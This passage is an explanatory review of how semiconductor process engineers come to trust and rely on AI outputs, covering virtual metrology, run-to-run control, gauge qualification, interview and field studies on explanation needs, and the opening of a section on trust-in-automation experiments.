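# What process engineers need before they rely on AI decisions in production: trust, uncertainty and accountability

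## How a chip factory controls its processes and where AI comes in

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. It deposits films of material, prints patterns on them and etches parts of them away, repeating this cycle many times, often on the same machines. *Artificial Intelligence in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2025 literature review by Jones and Abbas, reports that an advanced process has 1,000 steps or more. Every step has a process engineer responsible for keeping it within specification.

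For decades, process engineers have worked with physical measurements and fairly simple statistics. Machine-learning models now also estimate properties nobody has measured, warn of trouble, and suggest new machine settings. A wrong output can cause the fab to scrap costly product or let a fault continue for days, and the engineer will have to answer for it. What engineers need before they act on a model's output depends a good deal on how the fab already catches mistakes without AI.

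### One wafer through a deposition step

Suppose a step has to deposit an insulating film 100 nanometres thick (the figures in this example are illustrative). The wafer arrives in a lot, a batch of typically 25 wafers that travel together. The machine loads the recipe, which sets the temperature, pressure, gas flows, radio-frequency power and time for the step. While the film grows, sensors record the actual conditions in the chamber. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) gives ten readings a second as an example.

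None of those sensors measures the film, so the wafer goes to a separate metrology tool. This is often an optical tool, which shines light on the film and calculates the thickness by matching the response to a simulation. The reading, say 101.2 nanometres, goes on a control chart with the readings from earlier lots.

The process engineer's decision is usually trivial because the point looks like its neighbours, and the lot moves on. If the point looks different, she puts the lot on hold, measures it again and checks the sensor traces for a cause. She may then release the lot, scrap it, or rework it where the step allows, for example by stripping the film and depositing it again. Fabs that supply carmakers are stricter. Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch* describes how they quarantine suspect lots and inspect every wafer before they release, scrap or downgrade them to non-automotive use.

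The later in production a wafer is scrapped, the more work is lost. *A Literature Review on Sampling Techniques in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura-Munga, Rodriguez-Verjan and colleagues, 2013) puts the whole route at more than 700 steps and over two months, so a mistake near the end wastes weeks of other engineers' work.

### Control charts and the lots nobody measured

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. It is still the basis of statistical process control, which judges a process by its own measured variation. The chart has a centre line at the process mean μ and two control limits, usually at μ + 3σ and μ − 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation. If a film's thickness averages 100 nanometres with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limits are 98.5 and 101.5, so a reading of 101.2 passes.

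When measurements follow a normal distribution, chance alone puts 0.27% of points, or about one in 370, outside a control chart's customary limits, according to the figures in *What are Control Charts?*, part of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. A fab with 1,000 such charts and one new point a day on each would get almost three false alarms daily. Narrower limits catch more real faults but raise more false alarms. NIST calls the customary threshold arbitrary and says the choice depends on how much risk management will accept.

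Control limits describe what the process normally does. They are easy to confuse with specification limits, which describe what the chip needs, perhaps a film 97 to 103 nanometres thick. A film outside the control limits at 102 nanometres would still work, but it suggests that something in the chamber has changed. A process can also have a problem when every point is inside its control limits. NIST gives an example with 30 points, where the first 25 are above the centre line and the last five are below it.

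A chart can show only measured wafers, and fabs measure only some. Metrology tools are expensive, and inspecting everything would lengthen the queues in front of them and slow the whole line, according to *Impact of Sampling on W@R and Metrology Time delay*. A simple plan measures one lot in five, so with 25 wafers to a lot, 125 wafers depend on a single check. In *Dynamic Sampling for Risk Minimization in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Le Quéré, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues (2020) use the term "wafers at risk" for those a machine processes between two measured lots. They assume that a machine that starts to shift does not recover without maintenance, so every wafer processed since the last good measurement is suspect. Their model sets a maximum exposure for each machine, and the fab stops the machine when it reaches that limit. Delay adds to the risk, because a lot may go through further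 steps or wait before it reaches the metrology tool, while the deposition chamber keeps taking in new lots.

An excursion is an episode in which the process leaves its limits and puts product at risk. Fabs tend to notice large excursions quickly, but Price and Sutherland argue in *Process Watch* that small ones usually cost more in the end because they can last for weeks. In their illustration, a sensitive inspection plan exposes an average of 2.5 lots before the fab finds the fault, while a poor plan exposes about 40. At 25 wafers a lot, that is roughly 60 wafers against 1,000. Both worked for KLA-Tencor, which sells inspection tools, and they drew these curves to illustrate their argument, not from fab measurements. They also note that routine maintenance sometimes fixes a small excursion before anyone notices it, so the fab may never learn that it happened. The archives engineers use to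 train and test AI models can therefore contain unlabelled faults.

### Virtual metrology and run-to-run control

Virtual metrology is meant to fill the gap between measured lots. An engineer takes past wafers for which the fab has both the sensor traces x and the measured thickness y, fits a model f to them, and uses it to predict the thickness ŷ = f(x) of wafers the fab doesn't measure. Orji, Obeng and colleagues, in a white paper for the chip industry's international roadmap, name lower cost as the main benefit, through less spending on equipment and shorter cycle times.

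The trained model f becomes less accurate as equipment ages, sensors lose their calibration and maintenance changes the chamber. Such changes are called drift. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study with Samsung engineers, keeps one fixed model and adds two small corrections that update wafer by wafer. On unseen stretches of two production data sets, this method beat the strongest competitor by 6.1% and 10.1%, averaged over three error measures. However, the test supplied the true measurement after every prediction, whereas in a running fab that measurement arrives late or, for many wafers, not at all.

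The need to check the model also limits how much virtual metrology can save. Measured wafers are the only direct check, so a fab that replaces measurements with the model's predictions loses evidence about whether the model still works. A prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, could at least help the engineer choose which wafers to measure.

Run-to-run control adjusts the next run from the last result. Say a lot that spent 50 seconds in deposition, at about 2 nanometres a second, comes out at 102 nanometres. The controller shortens the next run, but correcting the whole error would mean chasing noise, so it typically corrects a fraction λ:

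new time = old time − λ × (measured thickness − target) / deposition rate

With λ = 0.5 the next lot gets 49.5 seconds. In *A blueprint for enterprise-wide deployment of advanced process control*, Moyne, of the equipment maker Applied Materials, describes run-to-run control together with automatic fault detection as a required component in all fabs. Process engineers are therefore used to software that changes machine settings by itself, but the kind they know is a rule that fits on one line. Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs* describes conventional controllers as rule-based programs that track drift or adjust one input when an output changes; machine learning uses many more factors, and the engineer can no longer check the calculation in her head.

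The two techniques can be combined, with virtual metrology supplying the thickness on which the controller acts, but prediction errors can then be hard to notice. Suppose the model has drifted and its predictions are 2 nanometres too high. The controller shortens the time until the predicted thickness is 100 nanometres. The real films are now at 98, below the lower control limit, but a chart of the predictions looks perfect, so engineers need a physical measurement to find the fault.

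### What a wrong output costs

Vendors tend to sort fab AI into predictive tools, which issue warnings, and prescriptive tools, which change process inputs. Dividing them more finely, by the consequences of an error, helps the person responsible for the wafers.

| AI output | At the deposition step | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "This unmeasured wafer has 100.4 nanometres of film" | Little harm while the fab still measures the lot; if it has stopped, a bad film travels on |
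| Alarm | "The pressure trace is abnormal" | A false alarm idles a machine and takes up an engineer's time; a missed one lets wafers at risk pile up |
| Recommended setting | "Shorten deposition by half a second" | Off-target film if the engineer accepts bad advice; a continuing fault if she refuses good advice |
| Automatic change | The software shortens deposition itself | Off-target film on every wafer until a measurement or a preset bound stops it |

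When the AI recommends a setting, it works in advisory mode, and a person decides whether to apply it. In a closed loop, it changes the setting automatically, without human approval beforehand. The ranking is rough, because a missed alarm on a badly leaking chamber can cost far more than an automatic correction that software limits to a tenth of a second. A prediction also moves down the table when the fab connects it to a run-to-run controller, even if the model itself doesn't change.

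An error at the upper end may do little damage, as in a case that the analytics vendor PDF Solutions described to Semiconductor Engineering. Engineers had narrowed the cause of a yield loss to ten process steps. An algorithm then pointed to one etching machine, where a closer look revealed an O-ring fitted wrongly during maintenance, which let gas leak into the chamber. If the algorithm had picked the wrong machine, the engineers would have lost some hours of searching and any wafers processed in the leaking chamber in the meantime.

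### How engineers qualify a new gauge

Fabs do not take an ordinary measuring instrument on faith either. Eastman (1995), in *Evaluating Automated Wafer Measurement Instruments*, wrote down a procedure for SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers. The engineer measures a wafer several times without moving it. The spread of those readings is the repeatability, σ_RPT, the best the instrument can do. She also unloads and reloads the wafer between sets of readings, and the spread this adds is the reproducibility, σ_RPD. Together they give the precision of the measuring system:

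σ_MS² = σ_RPT² + σ_RPD²

Six times σ_MS, divided by the width of the specification, should be less than 30%. For a specification of 97 to 103 nanometres, σ_MS must therefore be under 0.3 nanometres. A gauge that passes then undergoes a stability study, with at least three load cycles a day for at least 15 working days, which can reveal the effects of room temperature, humidity or ageing electronics.

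Eastman's thin-film case shows why this patience is useful. On a 9-nanometre oxide film, the readings changed after each loading and settled only after about 15 readings, or 30 seconds. The team suspected heat and ran a second experiment in which the instrument refocused without reloading the wafer. It saw the effect again, and ended up running four capability experiments instead of the planned two. The team accepted the instrument's precision but could not judge its accuracy, the distance between the average reading and the true value, because it had no suitable standard wafers.

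Engineers check a new gauge's accuracy against a reference, either a wafer of known thickness or an established gauge that measures the same wafers. They do a similar check on process machines, called a qualification run. After installation or major maintenance, they process test wafers, measure them, and run product wafers only if the results meet the step's requirements.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabs Begin Ramping Up Machine Learning*, Jon Herlocker, chief executive of the software vendor Tignis, says engineers qualify machine-learning models with the same statistical methods they would use for a traditional control system. Those methods only partly suit such models. A gauge study starts with repeatability, but engineers learn almost nothing from testing this on a fixed virtual-metrology model, because the same sensor trace always produces the same number, whether or not it is correct.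 Comparing the model's output with a reference and checking its stability over weeks are much more useful, but they take longer.

One remaining difference is that a model's accuracy depends on the data behind it. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on one machine or production line often perform poorly on another. The other difference is that engineers have no agreed counterpart to the 30% rule. Jones and Abbas list acceptance criteria, which define what is good enough for a modern fab, as perhaps the most important open challenge.

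### Trust, reliance, accountability and liability

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its job. For example, an engineer trusts a virtual-metrology model when she has seen its predictions match the gauge's measurements for six months and expects them to match tomorrow. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. If the model's errors stay within half a nanometre, even after a chamber clean, and the process needs no greater accuracy, the model is trustworthy for that use even if nobody in the fab trusts it.

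Reliance means acting on an output, for instance releasing a lot based on its predicted thickness without measuring it. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. People's trust in a model may not match their reliance on it, so a questionnaire about trust can wrongly predict what they do. For example, with forty lots waiting at the metrology tool, an engineer may release one based on a prediction she doubts. Her colleague may trust the model completely and still send the lot for measurement because the procedure requires it.

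Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and its consequences. If the released lot turns out too thin, the engineer who released it, or the manager who approved the model for that purpose, has to explain the decision at the review. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a loss. If chips from that lot fail at a customer's plant, the chipmaker may have to compensate the customer under a contract or court order, and may try to recover the money from its software supplier. The engineer could be accountable for the decision without owing any money.

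### How far fabs have got by 2026

Two virtual-metrology papers from 2026, one with Samsung authors and one with Intel Foundry authors, used data from real production. Daily use is harder to see from outside. Around 2023, Tignis told Semiconductor Engineering that a customer, a mature fab on an older process, was using Tignis models at several steps to reduce errors in critical dimensions, the widths of the features on a chip. Two years later, Jones and Abbas found no closed-loop control in the research they reviewed. Both accounts may well be right, because competition and confidentiality keep much fab work unpublished, as Nduhura-Munga and colleagues observed in 2013, and vendors have good reason to publicize their successes.

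In manufacturing generally, Lee and colleagues still see models that do well in the laboratory have problems in production with integration into existing systems, speed, and scaling to several factories. Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at Infineon for *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, published in May 2026, and report that AI was marginal in the engineers' daily work, which still relied on conventional statistics and manual checks.

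## What engineers say they need: interviews, fieldwork and surveys

Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at Infineon because research on explaining AI has mostly dealt with consumer products and hospitals and paid little attention to the people who run production lines. The engineers hardly used AI at work, but they had definite ideas about what would persuade them to act on it. The group was tiny and the interviews were short. People in chemical, drug, pulp and power plants ask for many of the same things, as well as some that the engineers didn't mention.

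### Four interviews at Infineon

Infineon is a German chipmaker, and Mević works at its site in Villach, Austria, and at the University of Sarajevo. Two of the four participants were unit process engineers, who keep a running step stable from day to day. The other two were unit process development engineers, who work out new recipes and judge how a system performs over the long run. All four were between 30 and 59 years old, and they had been at the company for between 18 months and 25 years. One had a high school education, one had a master's degree and two had doctorates.

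Each interview took place in person and lasted about 15 minutes. Seven of the 15 questions were about the participant's background. In the rest, the interviewer asked whether the organisation used AI, whether AI could replace physical measurements after equipment testing, what worried the participant about AI, and how it could be trustworthy for decisions about equipment reliability. The interviewer also asked who is responsible if an AI system causes a financial loss, whether the participant would like to know how AI makes decisions, and what information they would need in order to trust it. The last question was whether they wanted to add anything else.

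The participants checked their transcripts before the analysis. One author picked out the key sentences under each question, and the other grouped recurring phrases from those sentences into candidate themes. The two discussed the themes until they agreed. This is a common way to analyze interviews, but because the second author worked from the first's selection, a remark the first left out had little chance of reaching the results.

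The engineers generally expected the system to run beside the existing procedure while people compared the results, and none proposed trusting it from the start. "I would first run AI in parallel with our current human-supervised procedures," one said. They would look for strong agreement with physical measurements and for less scrap, and one mentioned correct predictions over several years. Fabs check a new gauge against an established one in a similar way, but over weeks. The engineers would also have more confidence in a system that could predict results outside the normal range of settings. That is a hard test because a fab makes few wafers at unusual settings, so the model has little training data for them.

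The engineers wanted checks to continue after parallel running ends. They asked for defined limits or validation from outside the system, and for an email alert when the system needs re-verification. One of their main fears was an error that nobody notices while the AI runs on its own. The drifted model that feeds wrong thicknesses to a run-to-run controller would be an example.

They also wanted to know how far to trust each prediction, and asked for both a confidence measure and a data-sufficiency indicator. A confidence measure might give a film's thickness as 100.4 nanometres, plus or minus 0.3. If the specification were 97 to 103 nanometres, an engineer could consider releasing that lot, but would send it for measurement if the margin were 3 nanometres. A data-sufficiency indicator would show how many similar wafers the model was trained on. Engineers need both because a model can give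 a narrow margin for a wafer unlike any in its training data.

The engineers also said an AI system must recognise maintenance, process changes and new products, and one pointed out that "every machine behaves differently". If a technician replaces a pressure sensor and the new one reads slightly higher, a model with no record of the replacement may predict a thicker film, even though the film hasn't changed. The engineer on shift would probably see the maintenance entry and discount the reading.

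The participants agreed that the people or departments that deploy and use the system, not the system itself, must be accountable for its errors, and that management should decide who they are before the system goes into production. The engineers were less interested in blame than in learning from mistakes and not repeating them.

With these safeguards, the engineers could imagine AI taking over some routine measurements. They complained that physical measurements after equipment testing can vary between runs, so staff sometimes repeat them several times before the results meet the specification. A model might make these retests unnecessary, but it would need to be trained on all the measurements, including those that failed, because the passing ones alone would make the equipment look more consistent than it is. The engineers saw much less scope for AI in developing recipes, since it lacks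 what one called the "feel for choosing the right direction". They preferred a copilot that flags anomalies and leaves the decision to a person.

### Two jobs, different questions

Mević and Krivić found that the two kinds of engineer wanted different things from an explanation. A process engineer with a lot on hold wants to know what is wrong now and where to look, and has little need to know how the algorithm works. A development engineer planning a new recipe asks how the model reasons, how sure it is, and what would happen if he changed a setting. The table simplifies their questions and gives invented answers for the deposition step.

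| Question | Who asks it | An answer they could use |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong, and where do I look? | Process engineer | "Pressure in chamber B has run high since Tuesday's pump change" |
| Is the system itself working properly? | Process engineer | "Last checked against the gauge 12 days ago; next check due in two days" |
| Has it noticed what changed? | Process engineer | "New recipe since this morning; measure the next five lots" |
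| How sure is it? | Development engineer | "100.4 nanometres, give or take 0.4, based on 600 similar wafers" |
| What if I change this? | Development engineer | "Five watts more power would add about 0.6 nanometres" |

The two groups also come to trust a system in different ways. Process engineers rely on procedure, such as scheduled validation runs and alerts when a value passes a safety limit. Development engineers want a long record that covers many process conditions. Mević and Krivić therefore suggest giving each role its own interface. *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, an earlier position paper on process engineering, had already raised the general idea, arguing that explanation methods serve AI experts and neglect process operators and other people who know the process.

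Each profile is based on only two people, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the job. Mević and Krivić don't report which participants had the doctorates or the 25 years of service. If both doctorates belonged to development engineers, their interest in algorithms might reflect their training. The profiles also overlap. Once a process engineer has found the fault, she will want to know what changing a setting would do before she changes it, just as a development engineer would.

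### What a SHAP score can tell an engineer

Many virtual-metrology projects explain their predictions with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It starts from the model's average prediction φ₀ and gives each of the n inputs a share φ of the difference between that average and the prediction for this wafer:

ŷ = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

SHAP calculates an input's share by adding the inputs to the calculation one at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes when that input is added. The order affects the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders, usually by approximation. Suppose a model predicts 100.0 nanometres on average and 101.2 for one wafer. SHAP might attribute +0.9 to chamber pressure, +0.5 to radio-frequency power and −0.2 to temperature, which add up to the difference of 1.2 nanometres.

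The SHAP scores show the engineer which inputs pushed the prediction up, but not what happened in the chamber. She can't tell from them whether the pressure really was high or the sensor has lost its calibration, and they don't show that someone changed the pump on Tuesday. They may not show her what to adjust either. If pressure and gas flow tend to rise together, the model may have learned to rely on pressure even though the extra gas made the film thicker. Lowering the pressure would then leave the fault in place.

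Mević and Krivić describe this mismatch. Their participants asked why a prediction was wrong, which parameters to inspect, how the output had changed over time and whether the system had taken maintenance into account. None asked for attribution scores, such as those SHAP produces. Mević and Krivić recommend fault-locating methods and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the model to give a different result.

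However, the interviews are weak evidence for judging SHAP. None of the listed questions mentions it, and Mević and Krivić don't report showing anyone a SHAP chart. People rarely ask by name for a statistical method that nobody has mentioned. The engineers did ask for some information that an attribution chart partly provides, such as which inputs the system uses.

The literature review *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) similarly concludes that factory operators can rarely act on such scores. In its example of a system that monitors workers' fatigue, SHAP identified maximum heart rate and the movement of a chest sensor as the main predictors, and a dashboard displayed a running fatigue score. But the dashboard gave no instruction that an operator or scheduler could follow immediately, such as moving someone to a lighter station.

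Power-plant operators liked a chart of this general type much more. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (2024), by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, five operators from the Boxberg plant in Germany tried a dashboard that flags abnormal situations and rated its parts from 0 to 4. All five gave their highest rating to a ring chart of the sensors that had contributed most to the anomaly. The chart would help them decide where to send a colleague to look for the fault, which is what the process engineers at Infineon also wanted.

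The way the Boxberg chart works helps reconcile the two findings. Its model is trained to reproduce the plant's sensor readings during normal operation. When something goes wrong, the reproduction no longer matches the readings, and the chart shows the size of the mismatch for each sensor. A big slice therefore indicates unusual behaviour in that part of the plant. SHAP, applied to a thickness prediction, can give a big share to a pressure sensor even when nothing is wrong with it. So the Infineon complaint probably applies more to explanations of predicted values than to explanations of alarms, although a mismatch at one sensor can still have a cause elsewhere.

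Operators at a pulp mill seemed to want different explanations for different purposes. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (2025), Zhang, Methnani and colleagues had five operators test a prototype that forecasts the Kappa value, a measure of how much lignin (the woody binding material) remains in the pulp. When asked what helped them understand why the model made its predictions, four chose the combination of counterfactuals and feature importance, a ranking of the inputs by their weight in the forecast. When asked what helped them find the right adjustment, three chose counterfactuals alone and one chose both. The operators' preferences changed with the question even though they all had the same role, so an interface that assigns each role a fixed type of explanation might be too rigid.

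The prototype found its counterfactuals by searching the mill's history for similar situations in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32, around the target of 30, and displayed the five nearest. This saved the operators a search they already did themselves. Zhang and colleagues had earlier interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish plants, who first plot related variables for up to the past eight hours. If the cause isn't obvious, they go back weeks or even a year to find a similar episode and see what worked. Some sensors in the prototype had the wrong names, a serious flaw that the researchers discovered too late to correct, so they told the operators to treat the prototype as a mock-up.

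*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the guidebook of the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), notes that feature importance often relies on correlations, while operators think about causes. It adds that developers see the model and its explanation as separate, but operators often don't. A poor explanation could therefore make operators distrust a good model. These findings all describe what people like and ask for, and experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve their decisions.

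### How much four interviews can carry

The Infineon engineers had little experience of AI, apart from one who occasionally used language models for coding and research, so they were predicting what would persuade them to rely on AI. People often get such predictions wrong, and the engineers had no chance to find out, for instance, whether they would still look at the confidence figure after a month or read the re-verification emails.

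Some of the questions also make certain answers likely. "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?" is hard to answer with no, especially for an engineer. "What information do you need about AI to trust it?" assumes that information produces trust. An engineer who cared more about an off switch or a manager's signature would have had to bring it up unprompted. Mević and Krivić report that all four considered explainability essential, but this is partly due to the wording of the questions. The question about trustworthiness asked only about decisions on equipment reliability, and an engineer might set a different standard for releasing a production lot.

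The participants said that long-term evidence should build trust in black-box models, and one said a system could earn confidence if "over several years" it predicted outcomes correctly and identified issues. This also fits poorly with the claim that explanation is essential, because explanation isn't strictly necessary if a good record is enough. Mević and Krivić nevertheless call explanation a gating condition, meaning that engineers won't adopt a system without it.

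The engineers may have had two situations in mind. While the system performs well, they could accept it on its record, as they accept a gauge that keeps agreeing with the reference. When it makes an error, the record doesn't help them find the cause, and they need to see how the system works inside. Several of their remarks fit this reading, because they wanted an explanation when something had gone wrong. If the reading is right, a fab could begin parallel running with an opaque model, provided it had a way to investigate errors before anyone relied on the output. This is only an interpretation, and four short interviews aren't enough to settle it.

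When the interviewer asked who is responsible if an AI system causes a financial loss, the engineers said who should answer for the error. In the reported answers, none of them identified who should pay, whether from the department's budget, by the company or by the software supplier. Leaving management to define accountability also doesn't settle whom it should hold accountable. Management could choose the engineer who accepted the recommendation, and she might then need more than she had asked for.

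Finally, all four interviewees worked for the same company, as does one of the two authors, and a single person interviewed them. Colleagues may be polite about a project they know someone has spent years on. Mević and Krivić call the findings exploratory and want larger studies that include managers, data scientists and maintenance engineers. The list of needs is most useful as a set of specific claims to compare with what people say and do in plants that have already tried such tools.

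### Engineers, operators and a tool that stands between them

The distinction between people who improve the process and people who run it is sharper in process plants than in the Infineon study. Operators work in shifts, watch the process from a control room, walk through the plant and respond to alarms. Engineers design and optimise the process, usually during the day. *Process industry disrupted* (Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, 2025) examines how both groups deal with data tools at a chemical plant and a pharmaceutical plant.

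Vegter and colleagues had developed relations with six companies, but management at four eventually found their plans too academic or too exploratory. At the chemical plant, a university researcher was still developing a model to predict production results. The pharmaceutical plant had recently introduced a tool for analysing its process data. The researchers list nine interviewees at each plant, among them managers, technicians, operators and data analysts. They also attended meetings and, because of the pandemic, followed operators on their rounds through a tablet. The fieldwork ran from 2019 to early 2021, so the tools are much older than the publication date suggests, but the working relationships have probably changed less.

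At the chemical plant, the researcher presented his model to a plant manager, a production manager and a senior technologist, who weren't impressed. One manager recalled that an earlier data project had produced physically impossible results. He said that even when such analyses were right, they tended to suggest something marginal that anyone familiar with the process could have thought of, like changing a temperature by a few degrees. The senior technologist thought the model could be useful for examining batches that had already performed badly. The group decided that it was too crude to give operators concrete suggestions and should stay with the technologist for now.

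The researcher had wanted people from different roles in the meeting, but no operators took part. The staff said operators had little access to video calls, and the plant manager also thought the tool was too immature to show them. He said operators train on fixed scenarios in which everybody knows what to do, and are rightly averse to technology that isn't transparent. If the staff deliberately raise a temperature and accept some loss of efficiency, the control room doesn't want a warning about it every half hour. Engineers are keener on new tools, and could interpret the results and give the control room suggestions the next morning.

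This arrangement sounds sensible, but it shows that a tool for engineers can also change the operators' work. The engineers would see the model and its doubtful points, while the operators would receive a new instruction, and perhaps a new scenario to follow, without having seen the evidence or had a say. Some engineers would have liked to go further. One said that only four or five of the 30 operators really understood the process, and another thought that "in principle the operator shouldn't do anything" unless the plant stopped or something abnormal occurred. An engineer had proposed automating a list of about twenty checks that an operator wrote out by hand, but the engineers dropped the idea because the operators were attached to the list. The engineer who proposed it laughed about this, apparently without asking whether writing out the list helped the operator keep track of the plant.

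The operators at the pharmaceutical plant had received a tool they didn't much want. A senior operator said that early on, while he was in another building, it emailed him a warning that the acidity in a process was shifting. The ordinary monitoring system hadn't shown anything yet, and he quickly fixed the problem. But the tool needed a second screen, which he couldn't watch for eight hours along with everything else, and he was the only operator who still logged in. He still liked being able to compare batches, and he wanted earlier alarms that would show when a value was falling. He said the plant did develop something like this, but "you don't know what the alarm is for".

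Vegter and colleagues infer from these findings that AI could strengthen engineers' control over operators' work. Their evidence is stronger on how this might happen than on whether it has. The chemical plant hadn't yet put its model into use, the checklist was kept, and operators at the pharmaceutical plant resisted by not logging in.

For a fab, the most instructive part is probably the experience of the one remaining user, an operator who received the kind of email alerts the Infineon engineers asked for. He found them useful, at least at first, even as others stopped using the tool. An alert does little good if nobody has time to follow it up or a screen to do it on. The Infineon study included no technicians or operators, who may have to respond when an engineer's new model raises an alarm at night.

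The pharmaceutical plant's data team used to present a model and ask operators what they thought. By the time of the fieldwork, a process specialist said, the team first asked which production problems were hard to identify and whether a model could help. The head of data analytics wanted users to be able to disagree with the model. She criticized models that work in theory but give the user only a message that the process needs attention, without a reason.

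### Where other plants agree with the Infineon engineers

The chance to disagree matters even more to people who have been through a failed AI project. For *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) spoke to five operators in a paper mill's control room for 30 to 40 minutes each. The mill had unsuccessfully tried an explainable AI interface with a feedback function. The operators now wanted short, direct and honest messages from the system, and were willing to correct it if they could see that their corrections made a difference. One expected to discuss a disagreement with it as he would with a colleague, until they agreed on a way forward.

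Like the engineers at Infineon, these operators wanted to see over time that the system worked. They also wanted to teach it, whereas Mević and Krivić report only a general hope that systems would retain knowledge from past errors. This may be because people who have never used a model have not yet been frustrated by seeing it repeat a mistake.

Engineers and operators widely agree that a person should make the final decision. The five power-plant operators interviewed by Dix and colleagues all said that AI may raise an alert but should never intervene on its own, and the Infineon engineers wanted AI to act as a copilot. Neither group seems to object to automation itself, and fab engineers already work with run-to-run controllers, whose simple rules they can check for themselves.

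Requests for information about uncertainty come from several industries too. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook advises developers to show uncertainty in every forecast, because no model captures all the disturbances in a real plant. When the project tested a dashboard for an ore-processing step, some users understood the uncertainty band around the forecast better than others. A fab that provides a confidence measure would therefore still have to check that people read it correctly. The development engineers at Infineon may find this easier than shift operators do, but nobody tested the engineers.

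Users also want to know where a model comes from. Inspectors who check circuit boards in electronics plants said in the project's interviews that they need to know who labelled the training images, who developed the model and when it was last updated. In chip production, Semiconductor Engineering's trade article *Effective UX/UI Is A Critical Link Between AI Insights And Yield Improvement* (2026) warns that engineers who can't see a model's lineage, its confidence or a link to the root cause may second-guess it or return to manual work. This is an opinion that isn't based on a sample, but it matches the interviews. An engineer who has to explain a bad lot may also need the model's lineage to find out whether the model changed the week before.

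These studies agree, but they are not fully independent of one another. The power-plant study and both pulp and paper studies have authors employed by ABB, which sells automation systems to such plants. The power-plant study and the one by Zhang and colleagues were also part of the EXPLAIN project, whose guidebook repeats their results. The samples are small, with five people in some studies and ten in others, and nearly all the participants are operators. The studies support the Infineon engineers' views on running the AI under human control, showing uncertainty and supplying context, but they add very little on who should answer for an error.

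### Stated trust and actual use

Large surveys could make up for the small samples, but the available figures are crude. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) also reports that nearly nine in ten engineers check the AI's mathematics by hand. The survey covers engineers in general, and checking a calculation at a desk is much easier than checking a predicted film thickness, which requires taking the wafer to a metrology tool. "Fully trust" is also a strange standard, because a process engineer who fully trusted her gauge would have no reason to run a stability study on it. Wide use, little complete trust and frequent checking together look more like sensible caution than a crisis of confidence.

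Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, write that plant operators and maintenance technicians turn software off the first time it produces a false output they can't explain. Both work for ABB and are reporting their experience, without a count of how often this happens. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a literature review, describes similar behaviour with advanced process control, which coordinates many variables at once. Operators used to controllers that each handle one variable can find it hard to follow and may disable it.

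If one unexplained error can end a deployment, the system may never build up the years of correct predictions that an Infineon engineer had in mind. That would be a good reason to collect the record during parallel running, when a wrong output doesn't ruin any wafers. An explanation might also help a system stay in use after its first mistake, but only if it fits what people can see for themselves. In a study of battery faults described in the same review, operators often noticed that the model's predictions didn't match the battery's actual condition. They trusted the model less as a result, and explaining the predictions may not have been enough to restore their trust. Lee and colleagues say that in manufacturing generally, even a highly accurate model can fail to earn trust if its explanations don't represent how the system really behaves.

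People may also have reasons for rejecting AI that they are reluctant to give an interviewer. *AI in Chemical Engineering* (Zandi, Young and Kuruppu, 2025), an article in *The Chemical Engineer*, describes a worker at a Sri Lankan glove factory who cut the data cable of a new robot because he was afraid of losing his job, a fear that no confidence measure would have eased. The factory then trained a team of operators, supervisors and engineers to install and run the robots, and the article reports that nobody was made redundant. At the chemical plant that Vegter and colleagues visited, a manager said that nobody was losing a job at present, but that he no longer needed to hire as many new people. The Infineon engineers said that AI might displace routine work with data but that they didn't find this threatening. They were speaking in recorded interviews about their employer's plans, which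 may have made them less willing to admit concern, and with doctorates or decades of experience, some of them may have had less to fear than workers on the night shift.

The glove factory's records were also unreliable. Towards the end of the third shift, workers who had to meet production targets recorded more gloves than they had made, and staff often falsified the figures for latex use. A model trained on those records would have reflected the targets more than the actual process. Fabs have less of this problem because they collect most of their data automatically, but people still write the maintenance notes and the reasons for putting a lot on hold. The Infineon engineers want AI to take such events into account, which it can do only if people record them honestly.

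## What experiments show about when people rely on AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can watch people decide instead of asking what would persuade them. They control the errors a machine makes and record when people follow it, when they overrule it, and the consequences. In the classic experiments, operators of simulated process plants chose between leaving a controller on automatic and taking over by hand.

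### A milk plant with a faulty pump

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, had people run a simulated plant that pasteurizes milk. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant in software to repeat the experiment. Raw milk collected in a vat, and a pump sent it through a heater. Milk that came out between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as product, while cooler milk went back to the vat and hotter milk went to waste. Participants set the heating by hand, but for the pump they could either type in each flow rate or switch on a controller that matched the flow to the incoming milk.

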